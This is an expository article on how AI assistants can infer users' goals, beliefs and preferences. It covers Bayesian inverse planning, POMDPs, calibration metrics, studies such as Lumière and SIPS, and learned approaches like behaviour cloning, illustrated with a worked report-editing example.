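# Theory of mind for AI assistants: structured and unstructured ways of inferring what a user wants

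## What an assistant has to infer about its user

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and desires to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. People rely on it in most conversations, because the words of a request rarely settle what the speaker wants. AI assistants face the same problem, because users leave out their reasons, their tastes and much of what they know. The assistant has to infer these from the wording, the material at hand and what the user does next. Some researchers build assistants around an explicit model of how people decide, and use it to infer a user's goals from their behaviour. Others leave the inference to a trained network, usually a language model (a network trained to predict text). Newer designs combine the two approaches.

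Wrong guesses can do serious harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures the effect of missing or vague information on how AI agents perform tasks. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask, which is reasonable. Unclear constraints caused a worse problem. Agents finished nearly as many tasks as before (2.1 points fewer), but compliance fell by 73 points, so a typical user got a finished task that broke a rule the request hadn't made clear.

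Agents sometimes notice that a request is incomplete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied agents that research a question and write up an answer, and found that when they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking. In three of four conditions, those answers lost more quality than the answers of agents that had noticed nothing, probably because the gaps agents notice are the more serious ones.

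### The report example

A user gives an assistant a long report and types "cut this report down". The user may have to meet a page limit (goal G1) or may want a report that a non-technical board can read (goal G2). Soon after the assistant starts, the user deletes the report's plain-language summary.

The assistant can tell from the typed instruction that the user deleted text because they wanted less of it, but not which text should go next.

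The goal is the outcome the user is trying to bring about, and it explains more. A user trying to meet a page limit (G1) can delete the summary without losing much, because it repeats what is in the rest of the report. A user writing for a non-technical board would normally cut the summary last. The deletion therefore makes G1 more probable, though how much more depends on how likely a user with each goal would be to delete the summary.

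But perhaps this user just dislikes summaries and finds them padded or condescending. That is a preference, meaning a taste in how things should be done that stays the same from one goal to the next. A user with this preference would make the same deletion under G1 or G2, so if it is the real explanation, the assistant has learned almost nothing about the goal.

The explanation may also lie in something the user believes, rightly or wrongly. Suppose the user thinks the board has already received the summary in a covering email. Then the deletion fits G2, since the user is only removing a duplicate. If nobody attached the summary to that email, the most useful thing the assistant can do is point this out. An assistant that had settled on the page limit as the explanation would look for more explanatory text to cut, and would make the report worse for its readers.

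AI developers also make some of these distinctions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith separate a user's immediate desires, which the model should read "neither too literally nor too liberally", from final goals and "background desiderata". The last are unspoken standards a response should meet, such as not switching programming languages, which a user might never think to mention. These three categories correspond roughly to the instruction sensibly read, the goal and the preference. The list also includes the user's autonomy and wellbeing, but has no separate entry for the user's beliefs. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise distinguishes doing what a person instructs from doing what the person intends, and adds that intentions can be faulty. Mistaken beliefs are one common cause of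 faulty intentions.

### Where the term comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the question of theory of mind in a paper about chimpanzees. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because an individual can use these attributions to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four 30-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that, for example, hung overhead or lay outside the cage. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution to the actor's problem. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff interpreted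 her choices to mean that she understood what the actor wanted and assumed that the actor knew how to get it.

They also took other interpretations seriously. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence by association, or choosing what she would have done in the actor's place. They thought association might be enough in highly familiar situations, but that new ones would require a theory. The current debate over trained networks and explicit models is about much the same distinction.

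Sarah's tapes did not depend on anyone being mistaken. If a person's beliefs are all true, an observer can predict the person's behaviour from the facts alone, without representing those beliefs. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner addressed this problem in 1983 with the false-belief task, in which participants predict what someone with an outdated or wrong belief will think or do. Children aged three to nine saw a character put an object in one place and leave. The object was moved while the character was away, and the children had to show where the character would look for it on returning. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' errors coincided with forgetting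 where the object had started, so memory was not the main difficulty.

Later work found that it is possible to understand others' goals without understanding their beliefs. In Western samples, according to the cognitive science encyclopedia OECS, children grasp that people can want different things well before they grasp that people can believe something false. Call and Tomasello's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but none at that time that they understand false beliefs. Similarly, an assistant that does well in tests of inferring G1 and G2 from ordinary edits could still fail completely when the user is wrong about the email.

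### Structured, unstructured and mixed approaches

A structured model has separate variables for a person's goals, beliefs and actions, and explicit rules for how goals and beliefs produce actions. For the report, it would have one variable for the goal (G1 or G2), another for whether the user thinks the board already has the summary, and a rule that gives the probability of each edit for each combination of the two. An engineer can inspect the model to see which part led to an estimate.

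In an unstructured approach, a trained network infers what the person wants without built-in variables for their goals or beliefs. It takes the document, the request and the deletion as input and produces a guess or a new draft. The network may have learned something that functions like those variables, but it may be hard to find. In a mixed design, a language model supplies parts of a structured model or is trained on an objective taken from one.

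Structured and unstructured approaches differ in degree. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Building machines that learn and think with people* (2024) for assistants that explicitly represent a person's goals, possibly false beliefs, and limited time and memory. They contrast this with letting such understanding emerge from training on large amounts of data, but their own toolkit includes language models.

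*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) compares systems that give a language model's reasoning different amounts of structure. In the least structured, the model reads a story and directly answers a question about a character. Another prompts the model to organise its reasoning under headings for the environment, observations, beliefs, goals and actions, but nothing outside the model keeps those entries consistent. SimToM, an earlier method, limits the model's reasoning to information the character could have had. The paper's own system, also called UserHarness, keeps an external record for each person and updates it in a fixed order: the environment determines what the person observes, observation changes belief, belief and goal together produce an action, and the action changes the environment. The language model still interprets the story and helps to check the record. Other systems in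 the comparison use procedures close to inverse planning, which infers mental states by finding the goals and beliefs that best explain the observed actions.

### An early assistant: Lumière

Structured models of users are older than language models. Microsoft Research began its Lumière project in 1993, and *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the system inferred what people using office software were trying to do. It was built around a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Lumière distinguished goals, the tasks a user was focused on, from needs, the information or automated actions that would make those tasks easier. The user's goals and competence influenced their needs, and those needs influenced their mouse and keyboard actions and the words they typed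 into the help box. The program used these actions and words to calculate how probable different needs and goals were.

Before building the assistant, the team had human experts try the job. The experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user thought came from an experimental help system. They could identify users' goals, but with difficulty, and they were typically unsure. When they guessed wrong, users often began to experiment with the features described in the advice. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more advice based on the same wrong guess. An assistant will make the same mistake if it counts a user's cooperation as evidence for its guess when the guess itself caused the cooperation.

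The prototype assistant for Excel covered about 40 problems and recognised about 600 terms in typed queries. It used evidence such as searches through several menus, sudden pauses and undone commands, and generally gave older actions less weight. It kept a lasting profile of the skills each user had shown. It also calculated the probability that the user currently wanted help, and offered unrequested help only when that probability passed a threshold the user could adjust. In one demonstration, a small window of suggestions appeared after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

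Much of this never reached customers. The Office Assistant, an on-screen character that Microsoft shipped with Office '97 in January 1997, used broader but shallower models that covered up to thousands of goals in each application. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not reason about the user's competence. It considered only a few recent, simple actions, and ignored those actions once the user typed a query. Microsoft also dropped the calculation of when to offer help, so the inferred suggestions appeared only when the user asked. The product is therefore weak evidence about whether the research design worked.

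### Measuring whether the probabilities are any good

A threshold like Lumière's is useful only if the probabilities behind it are calibrated, meaning that goals given a probability of 80% turn out to be the user's true goal 80% of the time.

Suppose an assistant handles ten requests like the one about the report. For each, it picks the more likely goal and estimates the probability that its guess is right. The user then reveals the true goal. The last column, which is used to calculate the Brier score, shows the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong.

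| Request | Probability of the chosen goal | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Six guesses in ten are right, so accuracy is 60%. A reliability diagram groups the predictions into bins by stated probability and plots, for each bin, how often they were right. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the 0.9 group was right four times in five, a height of 0.8, and the 0.6 group twice in five, a height of 0.4. Both points lie below the diagonal, which means the assistant is overconfident. (Ten predictions are far too few for a real test. One more hit in the first group would lift its point from 0.8 to 1.0.)

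The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, where zero is perfect. The result can depend on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin. Some measures need no bins, and *VOLTA* (2026) includes one in its survey of calibration metrics.

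The Brier score is the average of the last column, which is 2.25 ÷ 10 = 0.225, and again lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for weather forecasting, to give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they thought. Squared error does this because, if the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2, and with two outcomes it is exactly double the version used here.

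ECE and the Brier score can rank two assistants in opposite orders. A second assistant that makes the same ten guesses, each with 0.6 confidence, is right six times in ten, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first assistant's 0.225, because it gives easy and hard requests the same confidence. Brier saw this problem in rain forecasts, which are not useful if they all sit in the middle of the scale, even when they match the observed frequencies. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) adds that a score like Brier's does not measure calibration directly, and that a model far from the truth can still be calibrated. A comparison of assistants should therefore report both ECE and the Brier score.

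A model's accuracy does not show how well calibrated it is. Guo and colleagues compared a small 1990s-style image classifier with a much deeper modern one and found that the deeper network was more accurate but worse calibrated, with confidence well above its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families of networks that were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

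Many studies of mental-state inference measure whether an AI system agrees with human judges, rather than whether its inference is true. The rubric in *DialToM* (2026), a test built on dialogues, gives a system's inference 0 to 3 points for making the same core claim as a human's, with further points for tracing it to the same cause and for being equally specific. Agreement is worth measuring, but people can agree on a wrong answer. Five colleagues who see the deleted summary may all answer "page limit". If the user was actually writing for the board and was wrong about the email, an assistant that agreed with the colleagues would be mistaken but still get full marks.

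Scoring accuracy or calibration requires knowing the true goal, and usually only the user knows it. One solution is to start with a known goal and hide part of it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took complete descriptions of images, removed some of the details and had a language model rewrite the rest as a natural request. They then knew exactly what was missing and could count how much of it an assistant recovered. This loses some realism, because the researchers chose what to leave out, and a real user who leaves something out may not know that it is missing.

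## Inferring goals from an explicit model of how people decide

A structured model predicts what a person with a given goal and beliefs would probably do, and inverse planning uses that model to infer the goal and beliefs from what the person did. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call the predictive part a forward model and the inferential part an inverse model. Inference is harder than prediction because many goals can lead to the same action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this inference to vision, in which the brain must recover a scene from an image that many scenes could have produced.

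### States, actions, goals and costs

The forward part is the decision model, which gives the probability of each action for a person with given goals and beliefs. It is usually a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward or penalty for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past.

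Baker and colleagues used the simple case of a figure moving through a maze. The state covers the positions of the figure, the walls and the possible goals. The figure can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. A step north, south, east or west carries a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carries a penalty of √2 because it is longer. Standing still also carries a penalty of 1, to represent the wish to make progress. The penalties stop when the figure reaches its goal, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the shortest path.

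For the report, the state would be the current text and the actions would be edits. A user with goal G1 is finished when the report fits the page limit, and a user with G2 is finished when a non-technical board can follow it. The model would penalize, among other things, the user's effort and the loss of any material the goal requires.

Someone choosing an action has to consider later costs as well as the immediate one. The value of an action is therefore the negative of the total cost the person can expect if they take it and then continue as well as possible. Suppose the figure is in a corridor, two squares west of its goal. Stepping east costs 1 and leaves one more step, so its value is −2. Standing still has a value of −3, and stepping west −4. In larger problems, a program finds these values by working backwards from the goal, a method called dynamic programming.

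### When the person cannot see everything

A Markov decision process assumes that the person knows the true state of the world. Users often don't, and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for this. It adds observations, which reveal part of the state, and a belief, which is the probability the person assigns to each possible state.

Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the covering email did or did not include the summary, then notices a paperclip icon next to it. The icon always appears if the summary is attached, and appears half the time if it isn't, because people attach other things. The user's probability that the board has the summary should rise from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. The user then plans using that belief, and may delete the summary as a duplicate. If the attachment was actually the agenda, the assistant can represent both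 what was attached and the user's mistake about it.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to a person searching a simulated apartment for an object. The person starts by considering every place the object could be and rules places out while looking around. Opening a cupboard makes sense if the person thinks the object might be inside, even if an observer knows it isn't.

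### The Boltzmann rule

People don't always choose the best action, so the decision model needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The most common is the Boltzmann rule, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ Σ exp(β × value of each available action)

The exponential turns every value into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter, β, determines how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. When β is 1, the figure in the corridor steps east with probability 0.67, stands still with probability 0.24 and steps west with probability 0.09. When β is 3, it steps east with probability 0.95. The probabilities depend only on the differences between values. Each point of difference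 multiplies the odds of the better action over the worse one by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the values. Doubling every cost in the maze has the same effect as doubling β. A fitted β of 2 in one study and 5 in another is therefore not enough to conclude that people in the latter were more rational.

The rule is a convenient simplification. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies inverse planning to situations described in words, adopts it as a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic lapses, but acknowledges that it leaves out other ways in which people are only approximately rational. Ho and Griffiths call the assumption of rationality in general false. They say it is still appealing because, once a designer knows what a person values, it yields predictions in any new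 situation, whereas a list of known human biases gives little guidance about which bias will matter next.

Designers could instead learn the action probabilities from data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles. Entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. On a later set of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted choices better than any existing psychological theory, but a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with much less data. An explicit decision model is therefore most useful where records of similar choices are scarce, as they often are when a particular user is editing an unusual document.

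### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Inverse planning combines the decision model with Bayes' rule. The assistant needs a prior, the probability of each goal before the evidence, and a likelihood, the probability of the observed action under each goal. It multiplies the two and divides by the total across all goals, which gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ Σ P(action | each goal) × P(each goal)

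In the report example, let the page limit (G1) and the non-technical board (G2) each have a prior of 0.5. Suppose the user can delete either the plain-language summary or a technical appendix of the same length. Under G1, the two deletions are equally good, so the user deletes the summary with probability 0.5. Under G2, deleting the summary has a value of 0 and deleting the appendix has a value of 2. With β = 1, a G2 user deletes the summary with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e²), which is about 0.119.

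The user deletes the summary. The posterior for G1 is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.119), or 0.81. The answer depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of the deletion under G1 | Probability of the deletion under G2 | Posterior for G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.002 | above 0.99 |

The deletion is weak evidence of the goal if the user chooses almost at random, but it is almost enough by itself to identify the goal if the user almost never makes a poor choice.

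The result also depends on the prior. If one in five users who ask for a shorter report has a page limit, the same deletion with β = 1 raises the probability of G1 from 0.2 to just 0.51. Some systems derive the prior from the situation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* gives a higher prior to objects closer to the person, on the assumption that people tend to choose things within easy reach.

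The calculation so far assumes that the user knew what they were deleting. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a G2 user mistook what the passage was, and so chose between the two deletions at random. There are now three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the deletion | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit (G1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Board (G2), user knew what the passage was | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.09 |
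| Board (G2), user mistook the passage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The posterior for G1 falls from 0.81 to 0.65. The deletion is also evidence about the user's belief. If the user is writing for the board, the chance that they made a mistake rises from 0.4 to 0.74, so the assistant has to infer goals and beliefs together. An assistant that assumed the user was never mistaken would be too confident about the page limit, and it couldn't consider that the user had deleted the summary by accident.

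After each action, the posterior becomes the prior for the next step. Suppose the user then deletes a glossary but keeps an equally long technical table. If we again ignore mistakes and use the same values as before, with β = 1, the probability of G1 rises from 0.81 to 0.95. This calculation assumes that the two deletions are independent given the goal, which would be wrong if a dislike of explanatory text caused both.

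### Goals in a maze

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people understand one another's actions in much this way. Their 2009 paper tested the idea in three experiments. Participants watched a dot, which they were told was an intelligent alien, move through a maze 17 squares wide. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that paused before the alien reached one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the alien's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others.

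When the alien went round a solid wall, participants rated goal A, in the upper corner, and goal B, in the lower corner, about equally likely, since the path was efficient for both. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B and the alien still went round, they rated B much less likely. They considered what the alien could have done but didn't, which inverse planning does automatically by comparing the values of all the available actions.

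Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. One assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal, another that its goal could change, and another that it might visit a subgoal on the way. The remaining model was a simple rule, which guessed that the goal was whatever the alien had most recently moved towards. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. These are the correlations between each model and people's judgements:

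| Model | Goal during the path | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did surprisingly well in the first experiment because all the models made similar predictions on most clips. It failed where the latest moves fitted A and B equally but the earlier path fitted one better. In one such case, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had ignored the gap, while the rule gave them about the same probability. An assistant that considers only the latest edit would often seem competent but make mistakes on requests where the earlier edits matter.

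In the third experiment, people had to decide whether a detour was deliberate. A model can explain any path by adding enough subgoals, but each added subgoal lowers the explanation's prior probability. People inferred a subgoal when the detour was long, and more strongly when the alien passed through the same point from several starting places. The subgoal model showed the same pattern.

No single model fitted people's judgments best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. Consistent with this, the model that fitted people's judgments best in each experiment also gave the highest probability to the paths themselves.

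In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model worked best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model worked best with β at 2 for the same paths. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as random mistakes, so it worked best with a lower β, which represents a less reliable alien. A low β may therefore mean that the model is missing something, rather than that the person is erratic.

These correlations measure how well the model agrees with people, not whether its inferences were true. The experimenters designed the paths, and they chose β and the other parameters to fit people's judgements, though they tested the fit on clips they hadn't used to choose them. The results support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret simple movements, but they don't settle which mental process people use. The equations are consistent with an observer applying a theory of how others plan,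 or imagining planning in the other person's place, as Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah the chimpanzee might have done.

### Beliefs and desires at the food trucks

The maze model assumed that the alien knew everything about its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption by using a POMDP. In its main example, a student leaves an office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

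Most observers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The inferred goal isn't in the scene, so it explains the student's walk only if the student falsely believed the truck was there.

The model infers beliefs and desires jointly. For a single action, it multiplies four probabilities:

P(beliefs, desires, perceptions, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | perceptions, initial belief) × P(perceptions | situation) × P(initial belief, desires, situation)

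From right to left, the factors are the prior, the probability of seeing certain things from a given place, the resulting change in belief, and the probability of the action under the Boltzmann rule. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all possible explanations turns it into a probability. Each step takes effort, so walking round the building is evidence that the student expected to gain by it.

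The first experiment used the judgements of 16 people on 73 scenes. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed about the far spot. The second used different scenes, in which 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for a favourite food cart, and had to work out where three carts were. The researchers compared the full model with two weakened versions and with a formula that used only cues from the movement. The table gives correlations with people's judgements:

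| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model made it worse at inferring both desires and beliefs. This is the study's strongest evidence for joint inference. It also means that an assistant that needs only the user's goal may still have to model what the user believes.

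The movement formula matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the formula's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside each, and that they had to fit a new set of weights for each experiment (10 in the first and 48 in the second). The full model used the same principles throughout, which is a good reason to prefer it in new situations, but the belief ratings alone don't rule out that people judge beliefs from simpler cues.

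The researchers also excluded five of the original 78 scenes because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit the assumption of rational choice. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but an assistant can't exclude users who don't fit the assumption. Baker and colleagues also note that people may expect others to be more rational than they are, and a model that reproduces human judgements would then repeat this mistake.

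*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such inferences are useful as well as humanlike. People played a treasure hunt in which they could accept a small penalty to watch a computer-controlled player who knew where the necessary items were. A model that inferred the other player's goals and beliefs, and weighed the benefit of watching against the penalty, predicted how long people watched (a correlation of 0.83). It finished in 37.2 steps on average, close to the human average of 37.9. A version that also weighed the penalty but assumed both players wanted the same thing took 44.2 steps. Inferring the other player's goal therefore saved steps, though that player was a program and probably easier to predict than a person.

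### Making the calculation affordable

The simplest way to apply Bayes' rule is to list every possible explanation and calculate the probability of each, which is called enumeration. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) keeps a running weight for each goal. The weight starts as the prior, and the program multiplies it by the likelihood of each new action. Dividing each weight by the total gives the current probabilities. The method can also use an instruction as evidence, and so does CLIPS, an assistant introduced in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024).

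Enumeration is exact and works well when the list is short, but the list grows quickly. Two goals and ten facts that the user might be right or wrong about give 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, combinations. For each one, the program also has to work out what a sensible person would do, which may itself be hard. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, and they used approximate methods even for the food trucks.

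Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the work by following a sample of explanations, known as particles, instead of all of them. For the report, one particle might be "page limit, planning to cut everything that repeats", and another "board, thinks the summary is in the email, planning to remove duplicates". The program proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a set of particles from the prior.
2. When the user does something, it works out what each particle would have predicted and adjusts the particle's weight accordingly.
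3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones, a step known as resampling.
4. It may then alter some particles, for example by trying a different goal, so that an explanation it dropped early can return if later actions support it.

The estimated probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal. Using more particles makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. With too few, the sample may not include the correct explanation.

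### Recognising the goal behind a failed plan

Sampling doesn't remove the computation that planning requires. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by changing the decision model. People rarely plan everything in advance. They think a few steps ahead, act, and think again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An observer that assumes this doesn't have to calculate a complete plan for every goal.

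In the model behind Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a person searches for a plan until they have considered a certain number of possible states, then starts on the most promising partial plan found so far. This number varies at random and represents how persistent the person is. The search is also slightly random, and usually but not always explores the more promising options. SIPS uses sequential Monte Carlo, where each particle contains a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's actions have reached the end of it or departed from it.

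This makes it possible to recognise a goal from a failed plan. One test used a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems and single-use keys. The figure in the maze wanted the blue gem, which was behind two doors. It used its first key on the nearer door, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and could then no longer reach the gem. When the figure picked up the first key, all three gems were still plausible goals under SIPS. SIPS ruled out the red gem when the figure walked past the door leading to it, and identified the blue gem as the goal when the figure unlocked the door. Methods that assume the goal is always achievable can't infer this goal, because no plan leads from the figure's position to the blue gem.

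Similarly, a user editing a report to meet a page limit might spend an hour shortening sentences in the appendix and then discover that appendices don't count. The edits didn't bring the report closer to the limit, but they were still good evidence that the user wanted to meet it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals in ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements. A method using the ordinary Boltzmann rule reached only 0.51, even though it had access to the paths in advance. When the figure turned back to fetch a different key, that method kept favouring the original gem, because under the Boltzmann rule a person is fairly likely to simply undo their last few steps. The researchers describe the study as a pilot, and eight people are too few for firm conclusions about human judgement.

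Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one also measured how often the method found the true goal. The table shows the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, along with the average computing time per step:

| Task | SIPS | Ordinary Boltzmann method | Boltzmann method with paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
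| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary method was better on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. On the servers task, which has about 10³⁰, it did no better than guessing because it couldn't finish its calculations. The large gaps between SIPS and the ordinary method are therefore mostly due to how much computation the ordinary method needs, rather than a flaw in the Boltzmann rule. When the Boltzmann method was given the paths in advance, so that it could concentrate on the relevant states, it was more accurate than SIPS on all four tasks by this stage, though SIPS was ahead of it on three of the four early in the path. An assistant couldn't have the full path while the user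 is still working.

Many of the test paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which gave it an advantage, so the researchers also tested it on paths from five people. On these, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word task, so its accuracy did not depend entirely on the paths coming from that model. Zhi-Xuan (2025) continued this work in a doctoral thesis on machines that help people with their goals, infer the intentions behind their words and learn their norms.

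### What someone has to specify

All of these systems need a person to describe the problem in advance. SIPS needs a finite list of goals, and treats each as final rather than as a step towards something larger. For example, a user may want to fit the page limit so that a journal will accept the report, and might prefer to ask for an extension. Lumière's Excel prototype had a similar limitation.

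Someone also has to describe the world and the actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a formal planning language that lists the facts about a situation and states what each action requires and what it changes. For example, unlocking a door requires a key and uses it up. Some edits to the report fit this scheme easily. Deleting the summary requires that there is one and makes the report a page shorter. But a program can't look up whether a non-technical board can follow the text. The number of possible edits is also practically endless, whereas the maze had nine moves.

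Collins, Wong and colleagues see this as a general obstacle in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*. Most formal models of communication choose from a predefined set of things to say. They argue that models of theory of mind still have to be scaled up to realistic settings, where anything might come up at any time. Researchers are working to reduce the manual effort. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes newer systems that automatically select the relevant mental variables and work out how they are connected, and Zhang and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each action is.

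The values are probably the hardest part to specify. In a maze, a designer can naturally score routes by their length, but the values of 0 and 2 for the two deletions in the report example are assumptions. If deleting the appendix had a value of 1 for a G2 user, the posterior for the page limit would be 0.65 instead of 0.81, and with a value of 3 it would be 0.91. Even though Bayes' rule is exact, the assistant's confidence is reliable only if the designer chooses good numbers.

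## Inferring goals with a learned model alone

A developer can avoid choosing a value for every edit by training a network on examples of what people did or preferred. The network predicts directly from the user's words and actions, so nobody has to list the possible goals or describe the world in advance. But the training examples then replace the prior and the decision model, and the assumptions they introduce can be harder to find.

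### Imitating past behaviour

The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action from the current situation. A developer might train the network on thousands of editing sessions that began with a request to shorten a document. If most people who deleted a summary then deleted the glossary, the network would predict that a new user who deleted the summary would do the same. It would make this prediction without any variable for a page limit or a board.

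For routine behaviour, a learned model alone may be enough. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone stepping into a crosswalk, whose next move is easy to predict without knowing where they are going or what they believe. Similarly, if a user has corrected the same misspelt name three times in a report, an assistant can correct the fourth instance without knowing what the report is for.

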